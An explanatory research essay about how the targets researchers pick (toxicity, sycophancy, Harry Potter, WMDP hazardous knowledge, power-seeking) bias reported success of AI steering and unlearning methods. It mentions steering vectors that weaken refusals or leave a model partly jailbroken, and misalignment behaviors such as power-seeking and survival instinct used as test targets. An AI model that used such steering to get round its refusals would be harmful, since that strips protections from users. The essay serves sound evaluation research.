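# How the choice of target behavior biases the reported success of safety interventions

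## What does it mean to say that a safety intervention works?

A safety intervention is a change that researchers make to an AI model, or to its computation while it runs, to remove, suppress or alter a target, which is one thing the model knows or does. For example, an intervention might make a chatbot less toxic, remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or stop an image generator from producing nudity. Papers that introduce a new intervention usually test it on a handful of targets, which the authors pick themselves, and then describe the method in general terms. How much readers can learn from the results about other targets depends on how the authors picked the ones they tested.

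In *ODESteer*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a method for adjusting the internal computation of a large language model (LLM) as it writes. They call it a steering framework "for LLM alignment" in the subtitle and report consistent improvements on "diverse LLM alignment benchmarks" in the abstract. They tested three targets: helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the score for answers both truthful and informative rose from 45.0% to 63.2%. Toxicity fell from 0.226 to 0.116, and the adjusted answers beat the originals on helpfulness 58.2% of the time.

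These are good results, and the method also beat eight others on the main score for each target. They show that it changes three behaviors, on three benchmarks, in models of seven or eight billion parameters. Alignment also includes whether a model flatters its user, seeks power or accepts correction. A reader who takes the abstract at face value will expect the method to help there too, but the main experiments don't test this. Zhao and colleagues call their targets "three key tasks", and the main text gives no further reason for choosing them. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) has "Behavior Control" in its subtitle and demonstrates its method on refusal and emotion. Titles have to be short and no paper can test every behavior, but unless a paper lists the behaviors its claim covers, a reader can't tell whether two or three is a large or small share of them.

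### Five kinds of intervention

Both of these methods are forms of steering. Steering leaves a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) alone and edits its activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Suppose the target is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers collect questions *x*, each with one answer *y⁺* that shows the behavior and one answer *y⁻* that doesn't. They run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer *L*, a layer being one of the model's successive stages of processing. The steering vector is the mean difference over the *N* pairs:

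$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a_L(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

When the model answers a new prompt, they add this vector to the activation *h* at the same layer:

$$h_L \leftarrow h_L + \lambda v$$

The multiplier λ sets the strength. A positive value should push the model toward sycophancy and a negative value away from it. This method is called contrastive activation addition. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes vectors averaged over hundreds of pairs to remove noise, whereas an earlier technique used a single pair.

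Researchers score steering in two main ways. One is to give the model questions with two options and measure how strongly it prefers the option that shows the behavior. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) did this with the steering vector scaled by seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line through the results. Its slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. The other way is to let the model write freely and have a second model grade the text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used grades of 0, 1 or 2 for no, partial or clear expression of the target concept.

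An intervention can score well on its target behavior and still cause collateral damage, meaning unwanted change in anything else. Yang and colleagues therefore also graded fluency and ran tests of general knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Vu and Nguyen used shortened versions of six standard benchmarks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that most evaluations of steering focus on whether the target behavior changes, often at only a few strengths. That is a serious gap because the damage can affect behaviors very different from the target. In the *SteeringSafety* (2025) experiments, steering aimed at hallucination left one model partly jailbroken and much more biased.

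Unlearning does change the weights. Its aim is to make a model lose something it learned in training, such as a private person's phone number. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual objective as a sum of two losses, which further training then minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \text{forget}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(i)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{j \sim \text{retain}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(j)\right]$$

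The first term is computed on the forget set, the examples that the model should lose. A simple choice is to flip the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that training makes the correct answer less likely. Another is to train the model to reply "I don't know". The second term is computed on the retain set, the examples whose knowledge the model should keep, and the weight α sets how much this term counts. Researchers score success by asking about the forget set and measuring how much of the correct answer the model still gives, where lower is better. They check for collateral damage with questions from neither set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, divide this check into specificity (whether unrelated information survives) and utility (whether the abilities that the model should keep survive).

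Knowledge editing replaces one fact in a model with another. An edit specifies a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in), an old object (Paris) and a new object (Rome). The usual success score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Careful researchers also rephrase the question to see whether the edit holds. To check for collateral changes, they ask about neighboring subjects. A model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris. An edit can succeed on both measures and still leave traces of the old fact, so Xu and colleagues accept editing as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for the old association.

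Image concept removal is meant to stop a text-to-image generator from producing a particular concept, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or the style of Van Gogh. To test it, researchers prompt the altered generator for the concept and use an automatic detector to count how often it still appears. They then request ordinary scenes and check that the pictures match their descriptions and look as realistic as before. Some also request closely related concepts, since removing Van Gogh's style may also remove Monet's.

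In refusal training, a model learns from examples of harmful requests, such as one for help with a burglary, paired with refusals. Success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. This is checked against the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down, such as a question about how to kill time at an airport. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used both scores to test a repair for steering vectors that weaken a model's refusals. In one experiment on a Llama model, they dropped two constraints from the repair, one limiting false refusals and one protecting the intended steering effect. Judged by attack success rate alone, this version was the best of those they compared, but its false refusal rate rose by 50 percentage points.

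### Targets, populations and samples

A target can be a behavior, a body of knowledge, a single fact, a visual concept or a class of harmful request. The target population is all the targets a success claim should apply to, and the target sample is the set of targets on which a study tested the intervention. For *ODESteer*, the sample is three targets, and the population is whatever the authors and their readers take "alignment" to include.

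Tan and colleagues made it much easier to see roughly which population of behaviors their sample represents. They started from a public collection of over 100 behavior datasets, drew three at random from each persona category, and added the datasets used in earlier steering work, for a total of 40. Random drawing doesn't show whether the collection itself resembles the behaviors that developers want to control.

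A single study can also use different samples of targets for different tests or methods. Yang and colleagues scored most methods on 500 concepts but ran the expensive side-effect tests, including mathematics and jailbreaks, on a subset of 50. Their evidence about some side effects therefore comes from a tenth as many targets as their evidence about success. Because of the cost, they trained and tested one baseline, ordinary fine-tuning, on only 20 concepts.

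*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviors, how well steering works depends heavily on the type of behavior. The population of behaviors therefore matters. Testing one target thoroughly would be enough only if an intervention worked equally well on all of them.

### Three sources of spread

Scores for one intervention differ for several reasons at once, and a simple model keeps them apart. Let *y* be the effect that a researcher measures on target *t*, with prompt *p*, in run *r*:

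$$y_{tpr} = \mu + b_t + w_{tp} + e_{tpr}$$

Here μ is the average effect over the whole target population. The term *b* is the difference between the true effect on this particular target and that average, and its variance is the between-target variance. The term *w* is the difference due to the prompt, since the same steering vector may greatly change the answer to one question about sycophancy and barely change the answer to another. The last term, *e*, is the difference that appears when the identical test is repeated, because model outputs are sampled partly at random and training starts from random settings.

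Error bars in published tables often cover only the last of these. Zhao and colleagues reported a truthfulness score of 63.2% with a margin of 0.8, averaged over three runs. The margin describes how much the score varied between those runs. If a method cuts one bad behavior by 40 points, a second by 35 and a third by 2, a hundred more runs would make those three numbers very precise, but the effect on a fourth behavior would be as hard to guess as before. More runs average out *e* and more prompts average out *w*, but only more targets can average out *b*. Statisticians use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating a narrow margin from repeated runs as if it covered new targets.

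With few prompts per target, the raw differences between targets' scores will instead overstate the between-target variance, because chance alone will make some targets look easier than others.

The error so far is noise, which shrinks as the sample grows if researchers draw targets at random from the population. If they instead tend to pick targets on which the intervention does well, the average of *b* in their sample is above zero, and adding more targets of the same sort does not remove this bias.

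### How the choice of target can mislead

This can happen when researchers choose targets for convenience, choose them based on the outcome, or test different targets from the ones their claim covers. None of these requires bad faith, and researchers often have a respectable reason for each.

Researchers choose some targets for convenience, because they are easy to measure. Toxicity, for example, already has automatic classifiers. TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, consists of facts about fictitious authors, so researchers know exactly what they taught the model about them. Shared benchmarks also let researchers compare new methods with older ones on equal terms. This convenience causes harm when the feature that makes a target easy to measure also makes it easy to change, as can happen in multiple-choice tests. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*,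 built steering vectors from questions about social norms, in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With the original lettering, steering had shifted the model toward the intended answer by 4.63 on their scale. Under one reassignment, the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33, while the shift toward the old letter was still 3.00. Much of what had looked like control over a social judgment was a preference for a letter. On a different dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter, but a test with fixed letters can't distinguish the two cases.

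Selection on the outcome means choosing or keeping targets because the intervention works on them. Li and Kasneci restricted their main evaluation to "the three most steerable behaviors" (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) because Tan and colleagues had found that many behaviors barely respond to steering. The reason is sound, since their repair aims to restore a model's refusals while keeping the steering vector's intended effect, and a vector with almost no effect leaves nothing to keep. Sycophancy, one of three behaviors they later added on one model, shows the difficulty. By the ratio they use for the main behaviors, the repair preserved 481% of the effect, because the original vector moved the behavior score by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the repaired vector moved it by 0.226.

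The repair did lower the attack success rate on all three additions, which counts in its favor. Li and Kasneci also selected behaviors on which steering works, which is a less direct form of selection than choosing behaviors on which their repair works. Using the same three behaviors to report how well steering itself works would inflate the average. Even so, the main results cover behaviors that steer well, and the abstract offers "a general recipe" for interventions on activations.

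A mismatch arises when the targets in the test are unlike the ones the claim is about. Sometimes the real target is too dangerous to test. WMDP, a benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge, consists of exam-style questions, and Xu and colleagues point out that it measures how models answer those questions, not whether they act harmfully. Sometimes researchers simply treat all facts alike. Krishnan and colleagues complain that existing work handles the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada the same way as an author's phone number. If the purpose is privacy, the phone number is the kind of target that matters. A mismatch can also make a method look less effective than it is. Krishnan and colleagues found that facts which appear often in the training data are harder to remove, so a test on famous cities could make unlearning look worse than it would be on a phone number the model had seen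 only a few times.

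## How do researchers choose which behaviors and concepts to remove?

A researcher with a new unlearning method can take its targets from a public benchmark, which supplies the forget set, the test questions and the scoring. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library of unlearning methods and tests, names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks. Anyone who uses one of these also accepts its makers' choice of target. The makers of each benchmark had a particular kind of removal request in mind and needed targets they could measure.

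### Unlearning: novels, invented people and hazardous knowledge

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Their motive was copyright, since language models often train on protected works and several companies faced lawsuits over it. The books made a good first demonstration because the model contained detailed knowledge of them and any reader could check whether that knowledge remained.

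The Harry Potter books are full of invented names, which makes them close to ideal for Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. GPT-4 picked out about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and proposed a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich swapped in the substitutes, recorded which words the model then predicted, and trained it to make similar predictions on the original text. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books and steered the first away from words that this training had made more likely in the second. They concede that the invented names may have helped, and that non-fiction has fewer of them and conveys abstract ideas that the method may not reach. They also note that Harry Potter is so common in training data that a slight hint in a prompt can set off related text, which makes the books harder to unlearn.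 A textbook that a publisher wanted removed would probably have fewer invented names and be less common in training data, so it's hard to say whether testing on Harry Potter makes unlearning look better or worse than it would on the textbook.

Papers that report on removing the seven Harry Potter novels can also disagree about what the model should still know afterwards. Eldan and Russinovich call it an unwanted side effect if the model forgets the Wikipedia article about the books, yet their score penalizes any name or detail unique to the books, wherever the model learned it. *MUSE* (2024) uses the same novels as a forget set but puts related material from a Harry Potter fan wiki in the retain set. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), a later unlearning method, follows Eldan and Russinovich's 2023 paper and splits the series into 500 documents.

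Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *TOFU* that famous people are the wrong targets to study, because they have less need of removal and it's unclear what forgetting a former president would mean. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and invokes the right to be forgotten. It is very hard to work out what a model's training data contain about such a person, so they invented 200 authors and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

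In a trial set of 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them a birth year between 1970 and 1980 and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. To get more variety, the team then set each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other attributes before GPT-4 wrote anything.

The great advantage of invented facts is a known ground truth. Because the facts enter the model in one known step, researchers can build the ideal outcome for comparison, which is a copy of the model that trained only on the authors it should keep. For each question *q* about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio in both models:

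$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here *ã* is a reworded correct answer, the five *â* are wrong answers, and the exponents correct for length, since a long answer is less probable than a short one even when the model has learned it. The ratio tends to be low for a model that has learned the fact. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the ideal copy, and its p-value is the score for forgetting. A p-value above 0.05 means the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models. A model that produces only gibberish can also pass this test, so Maini and colleagues pair it with a utility score, the harmonic mean of nine measurements, which falls close to zero if any one of them does.

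For a fact that a model learned in its original training, an equivalent comparison would require training the whole model again without that fact, which costs far too much. TOFU gains its control by being less realistic. The model learns TOFU's facts last, over five passes through the data, in the same question-and-answer form as the test. That could make them easier to remove than a fact the model met in many documents and phrasings. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it is "by design". TOFU also gives researchers the exact text to forget, which someone would have to find before acting on a real request. But TOFU may be harder than real life in one respect, because the fictional authors the model should remember are just like the ones it should forget. In one of the team's experiments, unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of the fictional authors it should remember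 more than its knowledge of real authors or general facts.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) also uses invented people. Its 1,000 fictional actors are spread evenly over five European languages, and each has 20 facts, including an address, a phone number and an email address. Researchers can try to remove an actor's phone number and leave the films, whereas in TOFU the model must forget everything about a person.

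Unlike TOFU, RWKU, another benchmark from 2024, targets 200 famous real people. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, chose it for their first experiments because the model already knows about these people from its ordinary training, as it would in practice. But Maini and colleagues thought removal mattered least for famous people. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn, so RWKU may also make unlearning look harder than it would be for a private person.

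The other half of MUSE is BBC news articles published after August 2023. MUSE uses news and books because they are two kinds of text that "may frequently involve unlearning requests", and cites a lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. It divides the articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set. This makes the three sets comparable, which helps researchers check whether the model treats forgotten articles like ones it never saw. But a random split doesn't much resemble a real request, because a newspaper that objects to the use of its work will presumably want all of its articles removed. In MUSE the model has to forget one BBC article and keep another, possibly about the same event, which could well be harder.

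Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created *The WMDP Benchmark* for public policy reasons. Governments and AI companies were already testing whether models could help someone build a weapon, but those tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm. Li and colleagues pointed out that a low score on a few routes doesn't show that a model is safe on the rest. They worked with academics and consultants to write threat models (accounts of how an attacker might proceed) for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. From these they produced 4,157 multiple-choice questions, though later work counts 3,668. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

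The benchmark leaves out the most dangerous knowledge because publishing it would help attackers. Its questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Li and colleagues reason, for instance, that a model that no longer knows how to make existing pathogens more dangerous will also have lost much of the knowledge it would need to develop new ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that the two kinds of knowledge are linked inside the model.

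WMDP uses multiple-choice questions because a computer can score them and other researchers can use them easily. Its developers think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score depends on the question format having little effect. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of format on questions about famous people, using a method that trains a model to answer "I don't know". It cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple choice. The method had trained on plain questions, and multiple choice was the format least like them. WMDP might therefore be a hard test for methods of this type. A method better suited to multiple choice could lower a model's WMDP score and still leave it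 able to explain the same material in prose.

Three later projects leave out the benchmark's chemistry portion and use only biology and cybersecurity. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes all three subjects but measures forgetting on only these two. The library that Dorna and colleagues built uses the same two, as does *OBLIVIATE*, which has 350 documents on biology and 50 on cybersecurity. A general claim about removing hazardous knowledge based on this work would therefore rest on two subjects.

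Most of these benchmarks make it fairly clear what the model should forget and what it should keep. Lizzo and Heck (2026) warn in their survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, that forget and retain sets are often so different that results look too good. Forgetting how the toxin in Botox could be used as a weapon while remembering that it treats migraines, for example, is much harder than forgetting virology while remembering general encyclopedia text.

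### Steering and editing: targets from ready-made datasets

Many of the standard steering behaviors come from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of 154 datasets that Anthropic published in 2022 to study how language models behave, not to test steering. Language models wrote most of the questions. Many of the questions offer two answers, one of which shows the behavior. Contrastive activation addition needs such pairs, so researchers could readily reuse the data. The 2023 paper that introduced the method tested seven behaviors, including sycophancy, corrigibility and survival instinct, and took most of them from Anthropic's datasets.

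With the two-answer format, a vector can encode a preference for an answer letter, as Gao and colleagues demonstrated. The wording may also matter, because questions written to reveal a trait tend to state it bluntly, and a blunt contrast could produce a cleaner vector than the same trait would in ordinary conversation.

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination because deployed chatbots had shown these traits in public incidents. The method starts from a trait's name and a short description, so the researchers could have tried almost any trait. Choosing the ones that worried them makes sense for a safety team, but it meant testing traits that models were already known to express. A behavior that no model has yet shown might respond differently.

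According to *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, most steering studies look at narrow subsets of behavior, such as particular safety behaviors, sentiment or truthfulness. The paper supports this with examples rather than a count. The researchers chose its 50 behaviors to vary in abstraction and complexity, from punctuation habits to imitations of public figures. This range is much broader than usual, but they still picked the behaviors by hand. They took several from the persona vectors work, and the four public figures they name (Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking) are all scientists. Comparisons between their five categories are informative, but an average over all 50 behaviors would depend on how many they put in each category.

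Knowledge-editing researchers took one of their standard test sets, zsRE, from another task. It is a 2017 collection of questions about facts in Wikipedia, built for systems that extract facts from text. It gave editing researchers many questions with known answers, and reworded versions of those questions let them test whether an edit held. But the new answer in an edit is often the true one. If the model had already partly learned that answer, the edit will look successful even though it changed little.

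Each of the roughly 22,000 records in CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built in 2022, replaces a true fact with a false one that a model should rate as unlikely before the edit, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. Real edits more often bring a model up to date, for example after an election. CounterFact may be harder than real edits because a false fact has to override everything the model learned about the true one. But it may also be easier, because the usual scores don't test the consequences of an edit, so a model can pass by placing the tower in Rome even if it still gives directions there by the Paris metro.

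### How recent papers explain their choice

Papers that adopt a standard benchmark often describe it but give little justification for choosing it. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" and adds that invented data raises no privacy concerns. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses TOFU's three forget-set sizes. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses MUSE because it covers "varying domains", and *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses it because it was designed for evaluating unlearning.

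The illustrative table below lists these alongside other papers from 2025 and 2026. The first six came from searches for the benchmarks by name, so they can't be used to estimate how common each benchmark is. The other six provide a contrast because they build their own target sets, compare benchmarks or study steering.

| Paper | Targets | Source | Reason given | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
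| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | Biology, cybersecurity | WMDP | Tests suppression of hazardous content | Existing benchmark, two of three subjects |
| *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* | News, Harry Potter | MUSE | Covers varying domains | Existing benchmark |
| *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* | Invented authors | TOFU | Widely used, no privacy concerns | Existing benchmark |
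| *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* | News, Harry Potter | MUSE | Designed for evaluating unlearning | Existing benchmark |
| *OBLIVIATE* | Harry Potter, biology, cybersecurity | 2023 Harry Potter paper, WMDP | Follows earlier work for Harry Potter | Existing targets |
| *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | TOFU | Uses TOFU's own division | Existing benchmark |
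| Dorna and colleagues | Five datasets | TOFU, MUSE, WMDP | Most cited and used | By popularity |
| Ye and colleagues | 200 famous people | Own benchmark, after RWKU | Model already has the knowledge | Picked for fame |
| Savelli and colleagues | 1,000 invented actors | Own benchmark | Model can't have seen them before | Invented, with attributes sampled from lists |
| *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* | 50 behaviors | Own set, partly from earlier work | Range of abstraction and complexity | Picked by hand |
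| Zhao and colleagues | 3 behaviors | Existing benchmarks | "Three key tasks" | Picked by hand |
| Li and Kasneci | 3 behaviors, 3 more on one model | Earlier steering work | Steering works on the main three | By steerability |

None of these target sets is a random sample of everything that a general claim about unlearning or steering would cover. Some of these researchers did use random selection, but only after choosing a kind of target. MUSE divides BBC articles at random, and Savelli and colleagues sample birthplaces and hobbies for people they have already decided will be actors. Researchers can select the targets themselves at random, at least for steering. Tan and colleagues did so for many of their behaviors, and AxBench, a steering benchmark, draws its concepts at random.

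Separate scores for each target would help readers judge how the choice of target affects the reported results. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* scores biology and cybersecurity separately, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* compares its behaviors one by one in an appendix. Ye and colleagues report percentages averaged over people, which show a large effect of question format but not whether some people were much harder to forget than others.

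### Is it a problem that everyone uses the same targets?

Xu and colleagues list 15 benchmarks and ways of building forget sets that researchers can choose from. They classify targets by size, as a single record, a person or concept, or a whole domain, and they separate knowledge from behaviors and capabilities, such as using a particular tool. Some newer benchmarks deliberately vary one property. DUAL distinguishes facts a model learned in its original training from facts researchers added later, and DUSK uses documents that share some content, so the model must forget only what is unique to one of them.

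Xu and colleagues conclude that the way researchers construct a target can change how much a method seems to remove and how much collateral damage it does, even when the method and test procedure stay the same. These differences limit how far anyone can rank methods across studies. The researchers also recommend checking first that the model has learned the target, because otherwise there is nothing to remove.

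The same finding supports using shared targets, which some methods still lacked when Dorna and colleagues built their library. RMU, a well-known unlearning method, existed only for WMDP. NPO had different formulations for TOFU and MUSE, and UNDIAL had not been tried on any of the three benchmarks. A fixed benchmark also makes it harder to select targets after seeing the results, because a researcher who reports on TOFU can't drop the invented authors that the method failed to remove. Researchers can still choose among benchmarks and tune a method until it does well on the usual ones.

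Some targets also matter in their own right. A company that wants to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of its model doesn't need a sample of subjects other than biology. WMDP's questions are a reasonable starting point for that purpose, though the doubts about their format and how well they represent the dangerous material still apply.

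## How much does steering success vary from one behavior to another?

Computing a steering vector takes a few hundred examples and no training, so researchers can easily compare one method's results across dozens of behaviors. Tan and colleagues did this in 2024 with contrastive activation addition. Most earlier papers had reported averages over a few behaviors, which can hide the behaviors that steering doesn't change and the individual questions on which it backfires.

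### Forty behaviors, one method

Most of the 40 datasets contain 1,000 questions. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to compute the steering vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. Their main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each test question they measured the model's propensity to give the answer that shows the behavior:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})$$

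A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word or letter before converting the scores to probabilities. Steerability is the slope of *m* against the steering multiplier, and it can be calculated for a whole dataset or a single question.

Steerability varied widely between datasets and within them. On a dataset about whether the model would accept a new goal no more or less dangerous than its old one, most questions had similarly high steerability. On some others, including one about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the questions formed two separate clusters. Sometimes one cluster had negative steerability, and in several datasets steering backfired on almost half the questions. For many behaviors, the median effect of steering was so small that Tan and colleagues call them unsteerable.

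An average near zero can therefore mean either that the vector does little on any question or that it has strong effects that cancel out. The second case is worse for a developer, because the vector will make the behavior more common in some conversations while appearing harmless on average.

Poor settings don't seem to explain the weak results. Tan and colleagues steered each model at the layer that worked best on the validation questions. When they repeated the search on the datasets that steered worst, the best layer was the same for almost all of them. Different ranges of multipliers also gave similar results. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may be too small or poor in quality, that the model may not represent some behaviors as a single direction, or that the model may represent what people consider one behavior as several. Their experiments don't distinguish between these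 explanations.

One cause of the variation between questions was the answer format. Some vectors worked much better when the answer showing the behavior was labeled B, and others when it was labeled A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the word that showed the behavior also mattered, and "Yes" tended to be easier to steer toward. These effects appeared even though the training examples were balanced across all the combinations. They explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. The usual corrections for a model's preference for one letter don't help here, because they adjust the starting preference and not how far steering moves it.

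Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 of these multiple-choice datasets on the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends this work and compares the six most and six least steerable datasets, using vectors built from each of seven kinds of training prompt. For the most steerable datasets, steering raised the average propensity by 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the kind of prompt, and moved between 9.5% and 22.5% of answers the wrong way. For the least steerable, it moved about half of the answers the wrong way, and the average effect was negative with some kinds of prompt.

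Across all 36 datasets, between 29% and 43% of answers moved the wrong way. A paper that tested only the six easiest behaviors would have reported a much lower failure rate, even with the same model, the same method and accurate measurements.

### Can researchers predict which behaviors will steer?

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training examples. The steering vector *v* is the average of the differences Δ between paired activations, and if these differences point in similar directions, their average describes most of them well. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Directional agreement is its average over the *N* training pairs:

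$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They also measured how well the two kinds of example separate along the steering direction. They projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages, then divided the gap between the averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2})}}$$

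Datasets with higher agreement or a higher *d′* had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. In the thesis, Braun compared each of these two predictors with a dataset's steerability rank, its average steering effect and the share of its answers that moved the wrong way. All six rank correlations were statistically significant.

The thesis also divides the average length of the individual differences by the length of the vector they produce. This ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. If the differences within a dataset are about equally long, their average cosine similarity with the vector is roughly the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. So even the behaviors that steer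 well don't have a single direction that closely fits every question.

Cancellation also shortens the steering vector, so the same multiplier changes the model's activations less. Some of the difference in average effect between behaviors may therefore come from vector length rather than from how the model represents each behavior. Vector length doesn't explain as easily why more answers move in the wrong direction.

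Braun cautions that these correlations don't establish a cause, and one of the thesis's experiments supports this. Some of the seven kinds of training prompt included instructions to show or avoid the behavior, and others included worked examples. The instructions made the training differences agree much more closely, so ten pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. As Braun acknowledges, the test questions always had the same format, which may have favored vectors trained without instructions. Even so, comparing agreement across behaviors under one kind of prompt seems more useful than trying to increase it to improve steering.

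A researcher can calculate both predictors from the training examples alone, before steering anything. A paper could therefore use them to state in advance which behaviors its method should handle, and readers could check that claim on behaviors the paper hadn't tested. But a researcher could also use them to pick easy targets, which would inflate the average much as picking targets after seeing the results would.

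### Personality traits, pirates and Marie Curie

Nearly all the targets in these studies are attitudes or beliefs that a model can express by choosing between two answers. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Tetiana Bas and Krystian Novak had Llama 3.1 8B write freely instead. For each of 50 behaviors, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it or elicited something neutral, then combined these with 20 questions to compute the steering vector. They steered at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, they told a Llama model in the prompt to adopt the behavior.

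| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering would have looked slightly better than prompting in a study of personality traits alone, but much worse in a study of public figures alone. Bas and Novak argue that steering can change a model's general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. This would explain the large gap for public figures, though they didn't test the explanation on its own, for example by scoring an imitation's style separately from its biographical accuracy.

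The order of the other categories is less certain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and style reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment behaviors peaked lower. This is close to the reverse of the order in the table, except that public figures did worst in both comparisons.

Results also varied widely within categories. Among misalignment behaviors, steering raised the hallucination score by over 60 points compared with prompting, and power-seeking and sycophancy also showed large gains. The average gain for the category was only 1.9 points, so other behaviors in it probably did worse than under prompting, as psychopathy did. Among style behaviors, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. A paper that tests only hallucination and sycophancy, which are natural choices for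 a safety researcher, therefore can't support a claim about misalignment behaviors in general.

The trait scores also don't reflect how much steering reduced the quality of the answers. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 for the prompted models. Some steered answers presumably earned a high trait score because they showed the behavior, even though they ignored the question.

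### Why the two studies disagree about prediction

Bas and Novak also tested whether separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering success, and found essentially no relationship. Over the 50 behaviors, the correlation was −0.045 and the rank correlation was −0.122. With 50 data points, the usual 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.045 runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

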